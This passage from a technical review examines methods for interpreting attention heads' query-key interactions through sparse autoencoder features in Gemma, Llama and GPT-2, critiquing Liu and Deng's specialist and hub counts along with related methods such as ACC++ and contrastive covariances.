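This has a large effect once softmax is applied. If two key-side features differ by 5 in their interaction with a query-side feature, softmax gives one of them 148 times as much attention as the other. With the difference scaled down to 0.05, the ratio is only 1.05. Normalising features alone therefore makes a simulated head look more selective than the real one, which matters for labels that depend on the simulation, such as query specialist and key hub.

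The simulation also distorts attention in the opposite direction, because each feature competes with every other feature in the dictionary. In a real prompt, as Liu and Deng point out, perhaps a few hundred would be active. The extra competitors make it harder for any one key to receive most of the attention. Nobody can tell from the weights which of the two distortions is larger.

Liu and Deng tested whether normalisation changes the ranking of features. For 128 heads in eight layers of Gemma-2-9B, they summed each feature's scores over all its partners, with and without normalisation, and compared the two rankings. The average rank correlation in a layer was between 0.90 and 0.985 for query-side features and between 0.88 and 0.98 for key-side features, so the ranking by total score is fairly robust to normalisation. But this ranking could stay similar even if many individual pairs changed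 places. Both versions also use only weights, so the test doesn't compare either of them with the scale the model actually applies.

In their circuit analysis, Dunefsky and colleagues use one constant for the typical length of the residual stream. This puts unnormalised interactions on a more realistic scale without changing their ranking. The constant would be badly wrong at unusual positions, such as the first token in LLaMa2, where Cancedda found a very long vector.

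### Distance between tokens

In models with rotary embeddings, a pair of features doesn't have a single interaction. It has one for every distance $\Delta = t - u$ between the two positions:

$$s_{ij}(\Delta) = \frac{q_i^\top R_\Delta\, k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

The matrix $R_\Delta$ rotates the entries of the key in pairs, at a different speed for each pair. For a single pair of entries with $q = k = (1,0)$, the dot product is 1 at distance zero, 0 when the distance produces a quarter turn, and −1 when it produces a half turn. The product barely changes over hundreds of tokens when the rotation is slow, but it can differ a lot between neighbouring positions when the rotation is fast.

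An analyst therefore has to choose a distance $\Delta$. For a head that usually attends to the previous token, the relevant table is at $\Delta = 1$. Liu and Deng's formula in effect uses $\Delta = 0$, where the table describes how strongly a position attends to itself.

Rotation also brings back the two bias terms that cancelled earlier, because they now vary with distance. If the decoder bias roughly represents the average stream, the bias–bias term $s_{bb}(\Delta)$ shows which distances a head favours before any particular feature is active. An informal analysis of layer 13 in Gemma 2 2B used this term and found that one head mostly favours the previous token, while the other heads' preferences fall off more slowly with distance.

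Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, keep a single matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ for each head by applying the rotation to the stream vectors instead of the weights. They handle query and key biases similarly, by adding a fixed vector to the stream on each side. This requires inverting the head's weight matrices on the space of queries and keys without large numerical errors, which they checked is possible in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The head is then much easier to analyse, because one decomposition of the matrix works for all distances. But a feature's direction is now rotated differently at each position before it enters the matrix, so a table of feature pairs must still specify a distance.

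GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream instead of using rotary embeddings, so the stream itself contains position information. Ge and colleagues traced the attention of a previous-token head in GPT-2's third layer to a group of features that collect information from these position vectors.

### Shared keys and later layers

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, which saves memory by having several query heads share one set of keys. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys, so four heads share each $k_j$. The interactions still differ between those heads because their query weights differ. However, a feature with an unusually long key vector can stand out in all four heads' tables, and this shouldn't count as four independent findings.

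Liu and Deng take features from the residual stream after one layer and pair them through the heads of the next, so the SAE describes everything those heads read except for its reconstruction error. But a feature's decoder vector stays in the stream, and a head several layers later can respond to it. Liu and Deng acknowledge that their method misses features that mainly affect these later heads.

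The same formula works for later heads, but the layers in between add content that the earlier SAE doesn't describe, so the pairs account for less of the score. These layers may also overwrite part of the feature's direction. An analyst can instead use an SAE from just before the later head, but its features may not include the original feature.

Ge and colleagues avoid choosing a single layer by training a separate dictionary for each earlier module's output, with SAEs for the embedding and attention and transcoders for the MLPs. Either feature in a pair can then come from any earlier module, so the sum covers the entire stream apart from errors and position vectors. This makes the number of possible pairs much larger.

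### The size of the table

Even one dictionary of 16,384 features gives a single head about 268 million pairs to score at each distance. Gemma 2 2B has 8 heads in each of its 26 layers, which makes more than 50 billion pairs for adjacent layers alone.

The table contains much less information than its size suggests. Each query and key vector in Gemma 2 has 256 components, so the table has a rank of at most 256. The 16,384 query vectors and 16,384 key vectors together contain about 8.4 million numbers, which are enough to compute any entry in the table.

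The low rank also limits which tables a head can implement. If every feature attended only to its own partner, the table would have a rank of 16,384, so no head could implement it exactly. A head can approximate such a table, but unrelated features will then interact too. Each of these interactions may be small, but thousands of them can contribute to one score.

The informal analysis of Gemma 2 2B paired features from a layer 12 SAE through the heads of layer 13, using only the weights and ignoring rotation. It listed the largest interactions next to automatically generated descriptions of the features. One head's list includes a feature for conditional phrases or questions and a feature for technical terms about performance metrics. Each feature's interaction with itself is positive (0.328 and 0.322), and their interactions with each other are negative (−0.327 and −0.324).

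A single direction could explain all four numbers. They would follow if the head compares queries and keys along one axis, and the two features lie about equally far along it in opposite directions. The list contains several other groups of four with the same pattern.

In another head, 14 of the 31 largest interactions share one query-side feature, which reportedly represents numerical patterns or symbols in lists. Its partners include features for surfaces, set theory, punctuation and regulations. A long query vector would produce this result, because it enlarges every entry in the feature's row, even those that don't affect where the head attends. Comparing entries within a row would remove much of the effect.

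Some of the listed pairs are plausible, but many seem unrelated. Poor descriptions, the missing rotation and stray interactions could all explain this, and the lists can't show which matters most. Whatever the cause, ranking pairs by the size of their scores does not reliably show what a head does.

### Restricting the pairs to a prompt

Working from a single prompt narrows the search, since a pair can contribute only if both its features are active. Ge and colleagues use this in GPT-2 small. They first trace an output back through OV circuits and transcoders with the attention pattern fixed, then pick out the attention that mattered and split its score into contributions from pairs of features. The method takes a prompt and an output of interest, and returns a ranked list of pairs for each important case of attention.

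The clearest example is a sentence that contains "WebM" twice. After the second "Web", GPT-2 should predict "M", and an induction head helps by attending to the first "M". The largest contributions to the attention score come from pairs with a "Web" feature on the query side and a "preceded by Web" feature on the key side. Token lists could not explain this attention, because the key-side feature is active on "M" only when "M" follows "Web".

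This result is more convincing than the lists for Gemma, partly because using the activations removes most irrelevant pairs. But the two cases also differ in other ways, since GPT-2 small is an older and simpler model and researchers already understood induction well. Ge and colleagues say that their analysis is specific to its inputs and might not generalise.

### Missing and divided features

Every such table also depends on the dictionary. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built a better-understood dictionary for comparison. They used a task in which GPT-2 chooses between two names, and labelled each sentence with the correct name, the repeated name and the order in which the two first appear. They then computed features for the model's activations from these labels. They found that the query of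 one name mover head contains all three kinds of information. If its keys split the same way, a three-by-three grid of interaction types could describe its attention scores.

SAEs trained on the same task found interpretable features, but those features controlled the model less well than the labelled ones. The SAEs also split simple two-way distinctions, such as the order of the names, into many features that were harder to interpret. When two pieces of information were relevant, the SAEs tended to learn only the larger one, even when it was only slightly larger. If an SAE fails to learn a feature, a table of QK interactions has no row for it, and its effect on attention is included in the error term or attributed to another feature.

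Splitting a feature can dilute Liu and Deng's interaction scores only when the new features point in different directions. They argue that splitting makes interactions look weaker. If a larger dictionary replaces a feature with decoder vector $d$ by two features, $\alpha d$ and $(1-\alpha)d$, the first has only $\alpha$ times the original interaction with every partner. This is correct without normalisation, but their method rescales each decoder vector to a standard size, so $\alpha d$ has exactly the same interactions as $d$.

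### Learning features from attention

An ordinary SAE learns to reconstruct the residual stream, most of which a given head may not use. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) instead trains dictionaries to reproduce where a head attends. The method takes the head's inputs and attention patterns and learns query-side features, key-side features and a sparse mask that selects which pairs to keep. The method also needs a term for the interaction between key-side features and the query-side bias, the same bias–feature term that the softmax does not cancel in the expansion above.

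The researchers also tried the more usual approach of reconstructing the vectors and computing the attention pattern from the reconstructions. They needed about 16,000 features to reproduce the pattern comparably well, about as many as an SAE for the entire residual stream at that layer. They take this as a sign that much of the variation in a head's queries and keys doesn't affect attention. This is plausible, since a query can vary in directions that don't change its dot product with any available key, but they did not spend much time on the comparison and the dictionaries were probably not optimal.

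The learned mask deals directly with the size of the table, but its features belong to one head. An analyst therefore has to match them with another dictionary to find out how they relate to the features that other parts of the model use.

### Contrasting matched and unmatched keys

One can also look for the directions a head compares without training any dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that might guide attention, such as the category of an item in a list. For each query $q$ they collect a key $k^+$ that matches it on this property and a key $k^-$ that doesn't, while holding other properties fixed. They then compute

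$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big].$$

Whatever the two kinds of key have in common cancels out on average. A singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of directions ordered by strength, then shows which query and key directions carry the property and how many there are.

They tested this on small attention heads trained to find an item by two hidden properties. When the head had enough dimensions for both, the method recovered the correct number of directions for each. They then swapped the recovered parts of two keys, which moved all the attention from the original item to the other one. Swapping random parts of the same size had much less effect. This is strong evidence that the method finds the right directions, at least when the answer is already known.

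The researchers had created the hidden properties in this experiment, so they could also compute the true table of QK interactions between the properties' components. Each component interacted almost entirely with its own counterpart in heads with enough dimensions, but also with unrelated components in heads with too few. Stray interactions can therefore appear even when every feature is correct. Real heads have far more features than dimensions, but the problem may be milder for them because only a few features are active at once, whereas every component in the experiment was always present.

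Lee and colleagues also applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, where they found directions for semantic categories in heads that pick out items of a requested type. Scores split into contributions from the directions found and a remainder, which is the part still unexplained. But the method can find only properties that someone thought to contrast, and the model may divide those properties differently.

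### Using the head's own directions

A head's weights suggest a set of directions without any training or labels. The singular value decomposition of its QK matrix is

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_{m=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} \sigma_m\, u_m v_m^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_m \sigma_m\, (d_i \cdot u_m)(v_m \cdot d_j) .$$

Each $u_m$ is a direction that the head reads on the query side, and $v_m$ is the matching direction on the key side. GPT-2 small has only 64 such pairs per head, and every QK interaction is a weighted sum over them.

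Franco and Crovella used these directions in 2025 for a method called attention-causal communication (ACC). It takes a prompt and a case of attention from one token to another, and looks for a small set of contributions from earlier components whose removal would stop the head from attending there. ACC chose components and directions separately and worked with the scores before softmax. The successor by Franco and colleagues, ACC++, changes both:

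1. Split the stream into the outputs of earlier heads, MLPs and the embedding.
2. Project each output onto each of the head's singular directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight after softmax, taking competing positions into account.
4. Remove candidates from the highest estimate down, recomputing the attention each time, until it falls below a threshold.

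The procedure runs separately for the query and key sides. On the key side, it removes a signal from every competing position, because removing it from only one would give the others an unfair advantage. Repeating the procedure for the heads that supplied the signals gives a circuit for the prompt. For the task with two names, the new circuits are much smaller on average:

| Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
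|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Most signals involve a single direction. In another test, removing some of them from the model often changed its performance on the task while barely changing the stream, so the signals seem to matter. The small size of the circuits is weaker evidence, because the search stops as soon as attention falls below the threshold, which comes from a rule of thumb. This shows that the head could not keep its attention above the threshold without the removed signals, but not that those signals would be enough by themselves or that the remaining ones contributed nothing.

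The singular directions may not correspond to concepts either. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from texts in which it was strong, then tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A head's singular directions are always at right angles to one another, but the features the head compares may overlap, so one direction can mix several features.

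### Two methods on the same head

Ge and colleagues and Franco and colleagues both studied how GPT-2 small's name movers find the right name, but they used quite different units. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the answer is Mary, the second of the two names. Ge and colleagues found that a feature for an entity after "and" supplies the key that the name movers' queries match. On prompts with the same name order, Franco and colleagues found that four heads mark the correct name with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at "to", and a name mover then attends from "to" to the name.

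When the correct name comes first, both methods show the same heads relying on different information, but their descriptions of that information agree less closely here. Ge and colleagues report a feature for people or objects likely to be the main topic, while Franco and colleagues report more general signals about parallel structure.

The two methods' agreement on the second name is good evidence that the "after and" signal is real, because one uses learned features and the other uses directions from the head's weights. The result is still narrow. Ge and colleagues base their account on individual examples and call it non-rigorous, and language models wrote many of the descriptions. In Pythia-160M, the circuits that Franco and colleagues found varied more with the wording of the sentence than with the order of the names.

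## Tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

The name movers are a handful of heads in a small, old model. Liu and Deng worked on a much larger scale, computing QK interactions for every feature in published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They counted the features that look important to the next layer's attention, then removed some of them in the two larger models to see whether attention changed. This is probably the most direct test so far of whether weights can identify the SAE features that steer attention.

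### Query specialists and key hubs

The counts come from a simulated version of each head. Liu and Deng treat every feature in a layer's SAE as both a query and a key, which produces a 16,384 by 16,384 table of scores for each head in the next layer of Gemma-2-9B. They then apply softmax along each row to get $a_{ij}$, the share of attention that feature $i$ would give to feature $j$ if every feature in the dictionary were present as a key at once, each at its own position.

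Two labels follow from this table. A feature gets a label if it meets the condition in at least one head:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top 10}} a_{ij} > 0.95}_{\text{feature } i \text{ is a query specialist}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top 10}} a_{ij} > 0.25}_{\text{feature } j \text{ is a key hub}}$$

A query specialist gives over 95% of its attention to ten keys. A key hub receives, on average, over 25% of the attention of the ten queries that attend to it most.

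The criteria differ because a query's shares must sum to 100%, while a key's shares have no fixed total. A high total for ten keys therefore shows that a query is selective. Liu and Deng wanted hubs to matter to several queries and worried that a single query could make a sum high, so they chose a mean with a strict threshold.

A key can be a hub even if only three of the ten queries attend to it, because a mean of 0.25 over ten queries is the same as a sum of 2.5. No query can give more than 1, so three is the minimum. For example, a key that receives 0.84 from each of three queries and nothing from the others is a hub, since its sum is 2.52. A key that receives 0.24 from all ten falls short, with a sum of 2.4.

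In any one head, every feature can be a specialist, but at most 40% can be hubs. The 16,384 queries have a total of 16,384 units of attention, and each hub receives more than 2.5 of them.

### How many features qualify

The table shows the percentage of features that qualify, averaged over layers. Liu and Deng's main thresholds are 0.95 for specialists and 0.25 for hubs. They acknowledge that these are somewhat arbitrary and give the alternatives for comparison.

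| Label and threshold | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query specialist, 0.95 | 39.5 | 53.8 | 9.8 |
| Query specialist, 0.90 | 43.8 | 58.5 | 11.7 |
| Query specialist, 0.75 | 50.9 | 65.6 | 15.6 |
| Query specialist, 0.50 | 59.3 | 72.8 | 21.1 |
| Query specialist, 0.25 | 69.0 | 79.7 | 28.8 |
| Key hub, 0.50 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Key hub, 0.25 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 0.9 |
| Key hub, 0.10 | 8.9 | 17.5 | 2.2 |
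| Key hub, 0.05 | 14.2 | 27.3 | 3.6 |
| Key hub, 0.01 | 25.8 | 43.6 | 8.0 |

The models rank in the same order at every threshold. Llama has fewer specialists at the loosest threshold than either Gemma model has at the strictest.

The gap between the two Gemma models may mean very little, because a feature needs to qualify in only one head, and Gemma-2-9B has 16 heads per layer while Gemma-2-2B has 8. In Gemma-2-2B, 60.5% of features fail in all 8 heads. If heads were independent, about 37% would fail in all 16, so about 63% would be specialists, more than the 53.8% in Gemma-2-9B. Llama's low figures are even more striking because it has 32 heads per layer.

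Liu and Deng also averaged each feature's score over all the heads in a layer. Almost no feature passes the specialist threshold on this average, so specialists are selective in only a few heads.

In Gemma-2-9B, specialists are most common in the middle layers, and in some layers more than 90% of features qualify. Part of this count comes from features that attend to themselves, meaning the head would favour positions where the same feature is active. When Liu and Deng exclude these features, the counts drop, but many specialists remain. The drop is smaller in later layers. Liu and Deng suggest that features there draw more on other features than on their own concept, though this is only one reading of a simulated table.

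Key hubs follow a different pattern. Their share in Gemma-2-9B swings up and down between layers, reaching around 15%, with the highest peaks in layers 3–10 and 26–32. These peaks fall on either side of the middle of the 42-layer model, although Liu and Deng describe a rough inverted U for hubs as well as specialists. They propose that some layers consolidate important concepts for later layers to use. A simpler possible explanation is Gemma 2's alternation between local attention layers, whose heads see only the last 4,096 tokens, and global ones. Training may give the two kinds of head different keys. Llama 3.1 has no such alternation, so comparing the swings in the two families would help test this explanation.

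Their other evidence for a mid-depth peak is much weaker. The raw scores, before softmax, are negative on average in Gemma's early and late layers and strongly positive in the middle. To get this curve, Liu and Deng average each query feature's scores over all keys and then add up the averages over the $N$ query features. Since the score is linear in both vectors, the total for a head is just

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\;\bar q \cdot \bar k ,$$

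where $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ are the average query and key vectors. Adding the same vector to every key can make this number anything at all without changing the simulated attention. Liu and Deng use this fact to explain away Llama's negative averages, but it undermines Gemma's positive ones just as much.

### How the counts depend on scale

Normalising each decoder vector alone inflates the scores, and the counts are very sensitive to this. Suppose ten keys tie for a query feature's highest score, and the other 16,374 keys tie at a lower one. The ten receive 95% of the attention if the gap between the two scores is about 10.3. If every score were half as large, they would receive less than 10%. The keys would still rank in the same order, but the feature would no longer count as a specialist at any of the thresholds in the table.

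If each feature in a pair supplies a tenth of the length of the stream at its position, the gap falls from 10.3 to 0.1. Real text has fewer competing keys, but that doesn't make up for the smaller gap. Among 300 keys, a gap of 0.1 gives the ten favoured keys 3.7% of the attention, compared with 3.3% if the head attended to all keys equally.

The rank correlations of about 0.88 to 0.99 between normalised and unnormalised scores reasonably support claims about which features score higher than others, but they don't support the counts, because multiplying every score by the same number changes the counts but not the rankings. The rankings also use scores summed over all partners. For a query feature, that sum depends only on the average key, so it doesn't show whether the feature directs more attention to some keys than to others. The 53.8% for Gemma-2-9B therefore describes only the simulation,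 and the share of features that concentrate attention in real text could be very different.

Many specialists may just be features with long query vectors, rather than features that match particular keys. Doubling the length of a feature's query vector doubles every score in its row, which makes the softmax more selective. An analyst could measure that length directly, without the table, and check whether the specialist labels predict anything beyond it.

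### Llama's low counts

Liu and Deng offer four explanations for the small number of specialists and hubs in Llama, and they present them as hypotheses.

The first is dictionary size. Llama's SAEs have 32,768 features per layer and Gemma-2-9B's have 16,384, so the same number of specialists would be half as large a percentage in Llama. But Llama also has fewer specialists and hubs by count. The percentages correspond to roughly 3,200 specialists and 280 hubs per layer in Llama, compared with 8,800 specialists and 1,000 hubs in Gemma-2-9B.

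A larger dictionary also means more competition in the simulated softmax. The table of thresholds gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the extra features only double the background competition, a query whose top ten keys receive 90.5% of its attention in the larger dictionary would give them 95% in one half the size. Halving the competition would therefore give Llama a share close to the 11.7% it has at a threshold of 0.90, which is still less than a quarter of Gemma-2-9B's figure.

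Feature splitting could have a bigger effect. Liu and Deng's derivation of diluted scores doesn't hold for normalised vectors, but scores do fall when a larger SAE replaces one feature with several that point in different directions. For example, if a feature splits into two equal-length, perpendicular vectors that sum to the original, each has a cosine of 0.71 with the original. After normalisation, each vector's scores are 0.71 times the original's, plus whatever the part of it perpendicular to the original adds.

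Splitting can also remove specialists without lowering any score, because the criterion counts only the top ten keys. Suppose 96% of a query's attention goes to one key, and a larger SAE splits that key into twenty near-copies with the same score. Together the copies receive 99.8% of the attention, but each receives only 5%, so the top ten keys now receive 50%. The query is no longer a specialist, although the head's behaviour hasn't changed. Splitting on the query side instead increases the number of specialists, because each copy of a specialist is counted separately.

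These effects of dictionary size can be tested without changing the model. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the source of the Gemma SAEs, includes SAEs with different numbers of features trained at the same place in the model. If splitting and competition explain Llama's low counts, the share of specialists should fall steeply as these SAEs get larger.

Liu and Deng's last explanation is that Llama's features may act on attention several layers later, while the method covers only the next layer. This is possible, but the limitation applies to Gemma too, and there is no evidence that Llama relies more on later layers.

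The scale of the scores could also explain the difference. If Llama's heads produce smaller simulated scores than Gemma's, Llama will have fewer specialists even if its features match keys just as selectively. One could check this by rescaling each model's scores to have the same spread within a row and counting the specialists again.

### Removing the labelled features

The counts alone can't show that a label means anything in the running model, so Liu and Deng tested both labels by ablation in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used this procedure for each layer:

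1. Draw 100 features with the label. For each one, fetch from Neuronpedia the text on which it is most active.
2. Choose the head in the next layer where the feature scores highest on the criterion for its label.
3. Set the feature's activation to zero at the position where it peaks, and compare the head's attention with the original.
4. Do the same to a partner feature that is active at the same position, has a decoder vector within 5% of the same length, and fails both criteria in every head.

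A query specialist changes where its own position attends, so the researchers ended the text at that position and measured the KL divergence between the head's attention weights before and after removing the feature. A hub can affect only later positions, so they kept the rest of the text and measured the change in the average attention from those positions to the hub's position.

Only normalisation is applied between the SAE's layer and the head, so no other part of the model can amplify or repair the change. The experiment covers 18 model-layer combinations for specialists and 17 for hubs, each with 89 to 100 usable pairs. The table gives the range over these combinations.

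| | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | KL divergence of attention weights | Absolute change in average incoming attention |
| Median for labelled features | 0.010 to 0.246 | 0.0001 to 0.0029 |
| Median for partners | 0.00004 to 0.0017 | 0.00001 to 0.0002 |
| Median ratio within pairs | 43 to 2,161 | 9 to 37 |
| Pairs in which the labelled feature had the larger effect | 93% to 100% | 88% to 98% |

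Specialists have moderate effects in absolute terms. If a head splits its attention 50/50 between two positions, a KL divergence of 0.03 corresponds to a change to about 62/38. The largest median, 0.246 in layer 5 of Gemma, corresponds to a change to about 81/19. Partners typically have a KL divergence near 0.0001, which corresponds to a change of less than one percentage point.

The figures for hubs are harder to judge because each is an average over typically 50 to 80 later positions. Most of the medians are near 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. This could mean that every later position attends slightly differently, or that one of them changes by 5 to 8 percentage points and the others not at all. The second case would matter much more if the model makes an important prediction at that position.

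The results are very consistent across layers and in both models, which is good evidence that the labels identify features whose removal changes attention. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the features' weights. As in their test of semantic features, Liu and Deng did not match the pairs on activation, so the partners may have been only weakly active.

This can produce very large ratios. Suppose feature $i$ contributes $z_i c_u$ to the score of position $u$. For small changes, and leaving normalisation aside, removing it gives

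$$\text{KL} \approx \frac{z_i^2}{2}\,\operatorname{Var}_a(c_u),$$

where the variance is over positions, weighted by the attention they receive. The KL divergence grows with the square of the activation, while the change in attention to a hub grows only in proportion to the activation. If the partners had exactly the same weights as the labelled features but a tenth of the activation, the ratio would be about 100 for specialists and 10 for hubs. Liu and Deng report a typical ratio near 100 for specialists, and 9 to 37 for hubs.

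Activation may not be the whole explanation. The weights of the two groups must differ, since Liu and Deng chose the groups by their weights, and the average gap in activation may be well under tenfold. But the ratios don't measure how much the weights matter, and the smaller ratios for hubs don't show that hubs matter less than specialists. Dividing each effect by activation, or by activation squared for KL, before comparing the groups would remove most of the problem.

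Matching features on decoder length may have no effect in Gemma. Its SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) describes training JumpReLU SAEs with every decoder vector fixed at length 1. If the Gemma SAEs were trained this way, all their features already have the same decoder length.

The choice of partners also widens the contrast. The partners fail both criteria in every head, so the experiment compares two extremes. In the layers of Gemma-2-9B where more than 90% of features are specialists, the partners come from a small remainder that may be unusual. Liu and Deng also measured both members of a pair in the head chosen for the labelled feature, which may not be the head that the partner affects most. A fairer test would compare a feature's effect in its predicted head with its effect in the layer's other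 heads, which would keep the activation the same.

The ablation also didn't test everything the labels mean. A query specialist is supposed to direct attention to ten particular keys, but a KL divergence shows only that attention changed, not whether it moved away from positions where those keys' features were active. Removing hubs should lower the attention they receive, but the reported medians are absolute changes, so they don't show how often attention fell.

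The missing rotary term matters more for these untested predictions than for the results. Unless Liu and Deng's code adds the rotation that their formulas omit, the labels describe a head comparing features at distance zero. The ablation used the real models, which include the rotation, and the labelled features still had much larger effects than their partners. This may be because rotating a query vector doesn't change its length, so a feature with an unusually long query vector can have large scores at many distances. But the ten keys with the highest scores could be quite different at a distance of twenty tokens.

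The experiment tested each labelled feature on the text where it is most active, so typical effects are probably smaller. By the approximation above, a specialist at half its peak activation would produce about a quarter of the KL divergence it produces at its peak.

Each test also measured only the attention of one head in the next layer. A change in that attention affects the model's output only if the positions hold different content and later layers don't compensate. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) includes effects that pass through later modules when interpreting sparse features, but it is a separate method and doesn't retest specialists or hubs. No independent replication or critique of Liu and Deng's attention experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026.

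### Whether readable features take less part in attention

Liu and Deng's third experiment compares features that have readable token profiles with the rest. If a feature had to choose between promoting tokens and steering attention, the semantic features from their first experiment should have low attention scores. For each feature, the researchers added up its ten highest raw scores in every head of the next layer:

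$$w_i^Q = \sum_{h}\; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top 10}} s_{ij}^{(h)} .$$

They computed a matching total for each feature as a key, then compared the features that pass all three semantic thresholds with those that fail at least one and with a random sample of all features.

In Gemma, the two distributions overlap heavily. Semantic features tend to have slightly lower totals, with a lower mean and median in most layers. The difference is clearer among the highest totals. Liu and Deng used the 75th percentile across all features and layers as a common threshold, and a markedly smaller percentage of semantic features exceeded it.

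The researchers made two comparisons for Llama because its input and output embeddings differ. In layers 12–31, they used the logit profile and found a pattern like Gemma's. In layers 0–10, they used the embedding profile and found that semantic features have higher totals than the others. Liu and Deng call attention necessary for features that recognise incoming tokens, but the evidence is only a correlation between two quantities computed from weights.

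The totals are also an imperfect measure of how much a feature takes part in attention, at least on the query side, because they use scores from before the softmax. If a feature's ten highest scores in a single head are all 6 and its other scores are all 5.9, its total is 60. A second feature with ten scores of 2 and the rest at −8 has a total of only 20. After softmax, however, the first feature's top ten keys receive 0.07% of its attention, while the second's receive 93%. Subtracting each row's average before adding up the top ten would fix this, and it could widen, narrow or even reverse the gap between semantic features and the rest.

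Ablation would allow a more direct comparison, but Liu and Deng sampled specialists and hubs without separating those with readable profiles from those without. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether removing readable specialists affects attention less than removing unreadable ones.

Even so, the results are enough to show that a feature can have both a token role and an attention role. The heavy overlap in Gemma means that many semantic features have higher attention totals than many unreadable ones, and in early Llama layers the readable features have higher totals on average. The specialist counts also support this. In some Gemma-2-9B layers, more than 90% of features are query specialists, so if 20% of the features in such a layer were semantic, more than half of those would have to be query specialists too.

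## Combining where a head looks with what it copies

Liu and Deng's scores can identify a feature that attracts or directs attention, but they don't show the effect of that attention, which depends on what the head copies. Finding that effect requires combining QK interactions with OV interactions.

Take a target feature that reads a head's output at position $t$ with encoder vector $e$. Let $r_u$ be what it would read if the head attended only to position $u$. Leaving aside normalisation, biases and reconstruction errors, its actual reading $R_t$ is

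$$R_t = \sum_{u \le t} a_{t,u}\, r_u, \qquad r_u = \sum_m z_{u,m}\; e^\top W_{OV}\, d_m .$$

OV interactions determine each $r_u$, and QK interactions affect the attention weights $a_{t,u}$. For a single target, the earlier formula for a shift in attention gives the effect of a slightly higher score at position $u$:

$$\frac{\partial R_t}{\partial\, \text{score}_{t,u}} = a_{t,u}\,(r_u - R_t) .$$

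A pair of features with a large QK interaction therefore raises the target's reading if position $u$ supplies more of what the target reads than the head already gets on average, and lowers it if the position supplies less.

### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, used the two kinds of interaction to write rules for what activates features of attention outputs in GPT-2 small. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, had already trained SAEs on these outputs and estimated that at least 90% of the model's heads have several unrelated roles. Describing a feature of a head's output is therefore more promising than describing the head itself.

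Kissane and colleagues used one SAE for all the heads in a layer, so that a feature could draw on several of them. Friedman and colleagues trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features for each head, so there is only one attention pattern to explain for each target. For the inputs, they used a published SAE with 24,576 features per layer.

Each rule involves a key feature, a query feature and a target. Friedman and colleagues calculate an attention score for the key and query features, which is their QK interaction without the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. They also calculate a value score for the key feature and the target. This is an OV interaction, except that it stops at the head's 64-entry output, before the matrix $W_O$. They describe three types of rule:

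- A skip-gram rule has the form "key ... query promotes the feature", with any number of tokens in between. One feature in the first layer fires on "then" in sentences like "If that's his attitude, then". Its top key feature is for "If" (value score 0.139), and the query feature that best matches this key is for "then" (attention score 0.132).
- An absence rule involves a distractor, which is a key feature that draws attention away from the useful key and so suppresses the target. Another first-layer feature fires on "com" at the end of web addresses, but not if "twitter" appears in the text.
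- A counting rule depends on how often something appears. One feature of head 10 in the first layer tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times.

A head can count occurrences of a token if it can put the rest of its attention elsewhere, such as on the first token. It needs this because softmax makes the attention weights sum to one. Suppose each "games" gets a quarter as much attention as the first token. One occurrence then gets 20% of the attention, two together get 33%, and four get 50%. A target that fires when "games" gets at least 30% of the attention will fire from the second occurrence onwards.

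Two kinds of token can also have opposite effects on the target. If $n$ tokens each raise it, $m$ each lower it by the same amount, and all of them get equal attention, the reading is proportional to $(n-m)/(n+m)$, which is positive only when the first kind is more common. A head could use this to check whether every opening bracket has a closing one. Friedman and colleagues found a few counting features in GPT-2 but did not measure how common such features are.

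### Testing the skip-gram rules

With 24,576 query features and as many key features, a head has about 604 million possible pairs. To narrow them down, the researchers took the 100 key features with the highest value scores for a target, and for each of these the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They then ranked these 10,000 pairs in two ways. The weight-based ranking multiplies a pair's attention score by its value score. The gradient-based ranking puts a multiplier on each pair's attention score and measures, on a small set of texts, how much the target's activation changes when the multiplier changes slightly.

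The derivative above partly justifies the weight-based ranking. If the key feature is the only thing at its position that the target reads, then $r_u$ is proportional to its value score, and the effect of drawing attention there grows with the product of the two scores. But the ranking leaves out $R_t$, what the head gets from all positions together.

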